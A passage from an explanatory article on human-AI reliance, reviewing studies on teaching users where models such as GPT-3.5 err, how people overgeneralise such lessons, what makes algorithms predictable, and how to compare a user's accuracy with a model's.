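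The researchers tested the course on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads with help from an image-recognition model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already well behind the best when the study appeared.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
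| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the road pictures by 5.4 points, which was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). But another group, whose lessons had examples and feedback but no written rules, reached 80.4%. The full lessons did only 2.2 points better, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the written rules added anything to practice with feedback.

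On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which often already indicated uncertainty, for example by stating that the question lacked necessary information. Second, the participants were far less accurate than the AI. IntegrAI's imprecise descriptions may also have contributed. The gap in accuracy can hide the effect of even a perfect lesson.

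### Knowing that the model fails without having a better answer

Suppose a region contains a share q of all questions. The model is right on a share m of them, and the user alone would be right on a share u. If the user stops using the model there, overall accuracy changes by

q(u − m).

Suppose a model gets 40% of logic questions right, and logic questions make up 20% of a test. A user who would get 60% of them right alone gains four percentage points on the test by ignoring the model on logic, while a user who would get 30% right loses two. Both users have correctly learned that the model usually fails at logic, but the second should still follow it if the test requires an answer. Outside such a test, the second user could ask an expert or leave the question open, so the lesson would have a value that forced-choice accuracy doesn't measure.

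Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether users could predict failures. Their 20 participants read 20 MMLU questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. The participants then studied the lessons IntegrAI had produced for the earlier experiment and answered the same 20 questions again in a new order. Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large (d = 0.88).

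The p-value follows from d and the sample size, so these two figures are not separate evidence. If d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains, a test comparing each person's scores before and after has a test statistic of d√n, where n is the number of people. Here that is 0.88 × √20 ≈ 3.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.0009. On this definition of d, the average gain was large relative to how much the gains varied between people, but we can't tell from this how far the scores rose.

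The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much participants would have improved by answering the same questions twice without any lessons. Because the questions were the same, the study also doesn't show that people could apply the lessons to new ones. The participants were doctoral students in language technology from the researchers' own network, and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but some wrote nonsense and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood them. Friends who can ask questions are probably more patient learners than most users would be.

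The scoring also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Participants earned a point for giving the answer that the lessons implied. Five of the 20 questions matched no lesson, so the expected answer was "uncertain". Participants could not know this before the lessons, and their score on these questions rose from zero to 63% afterwards. If all 20 questions counted equally, this alone would raise the average score by a quarter of 63 points, or about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it, so most of the improvement may come from these five questions. Recognising that no rule applies is useful, but the initial score of zero partly reflects the scoring scheme, not false beliefs about the model.

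### When people apply a lesson too widely

The lessons helped on nine of the 14 exam subjects, made no difference on one and hurt on four. The table shows some of the results.

| Subject | Score before lessons | Score after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
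| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons mentioned all but one of the subjects on which participants' predictions improved, and none of the four on which they got worse. Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants applied the lessons to these four anyway. One lesson stated that the AI does well on sociology questions, and participants seem to have counted moral dilemmas among them. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and only 3 times afterwards, although failure was the expected answer. Another lesson warned against using the AI for mathematical calculations. Participants apparently applied it to statistics and machine learning, where they were supposed to use the AI.

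Each subject accounts for at most a few dozen answers, so the smaller changes may be due to chance, but the fall on moral scenarios is harder to explain that way. People had been rightly suspicious of the model on these questions, but a lesson about something else made them confident in it. A developer who tests only the subjects a lesson names would miss this kind of harm.

### Which rules can people apply?

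A theory about a related task helps explain why some lessons work better than others. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it meets three criteria.

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
- **Compact:** people can grasp its behaviour as one idea, not as a mixture of unrelated ones.
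- **Aligned:** people and the algorithm agree on how the idea applies to particular cases.

They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 ways of ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

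| Ranking | Unmet criteria |
|---|---|
| Most likes | None |
| Most toxic, according to a neural network | None |
| Most commas relative to other punctuation | Available |
| Best written or worst written, depending on the number of likes | Compact |
| Most likes, with random noise added | Aligned |

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the others. Even the hardest algorithm to predict in the first group averaged 79.6%, above the 61.6% for the easiest in the second. The program's complexity mattered much less. Participants could predict a neural network's judgement of toxicity, but did little better than guessing when the ranking depended on a simple count of commas.

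The main obstacle was discovering the rule. Participants whose description fully matched the algorithm predicted correctly 97.5% of the time. But when an algorithm failed any of the criteria, fewer than 1% of participants described it well. A written lesson can remove this obstacle by stating the rule, since someone who knows that a feed depends on commas can presumably count them.

Telling people a rule does not make it compact or aligned, however. "Red and square, or small and circle", one of the error rules in the CAJA game, is still two separate ideas after someone explains it. "Questions related to sociology" is a familiar and compact idea, but the questions IntegrAI grouped under it evidently differed from those people would put there. "Fractions with different denominators" leaves much less room for disagreement. Even when everyone agrees which cases a rule covers, users will predict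 individual errors badly if the model errs on only some of them.

Popowski and colleagues studied predictions of what an algorithm does, not of when it errs. People can predict the output of a good classifier of cats and dogs because they would give the same answers themselves, but they don't share its answers when it errs. To teach users where a model errs, a developer would need an error region that is itself available, compact and aligned, and a model may not have one. The researchers also used their own judgement to decide which algorithms met which criteria, so a developer has no simple way to measure whether a new lesson will meet them.

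### Comparing the user's chances with the model's

Even a user who knows exactly where a model is weak has to decide whether they would do better alone. Lessons about the model inform the user only about m in the formula q(u − m). In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated both u and m for each case in a task where people predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They estimated the user's chance of being right in four steps.

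1. The user judges 20 cases without help.
2. A program fits a decision tree to these judgements and converts it into rules that describe how the user decides.
3. The user corrects any rules that don't match their own reasoning.
4. For each new case, the program applies the user's rules to similar past cases with known incomes. The share it gets right, with closer cases counting for more, is the estimate.

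Suppose the model is 60% confident in its prediction. A user whose own rules are right on 50% of similar cases should accept the prediction, but a user whose rules are right on 80% should not. A system that warns users whenever confidence is below 70% would warn them both.

The study tested three ways of using this comparison. The first showed users both estimates. When a user's estimated chance of being right was higher than the model's, the second had them answer before seeing the model's recommendation, and the third showed them only an explanation, without the recommendation. The model was right 70% of the time, and 289 people gave usable results.

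| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.1% |
| Model's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| User answers first when likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation withheld when user is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three methods did better than displaying the model's confidence, though only the second method's advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for the other two). Users accepted fewer wrong recommendations and about as many right ones. However, they sometimes missed a correct recommendation because the program withheld it after predicting that they would do better alone.

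These methods guide users case by case, so users don't have to learn or remember a rule about the model. But users have to accept a program's estimate of their own ability, and 14 of the people who saw both estimates doubted that the estimate of their ability could be accurate. Ma and colleagues also needed similar cases with known outcomes, and a task simple enough for a short list of rules to describe how a person decides. Predicting income from a few attributes meets both conditions, but the varied questions people ask a language model mostly don't.
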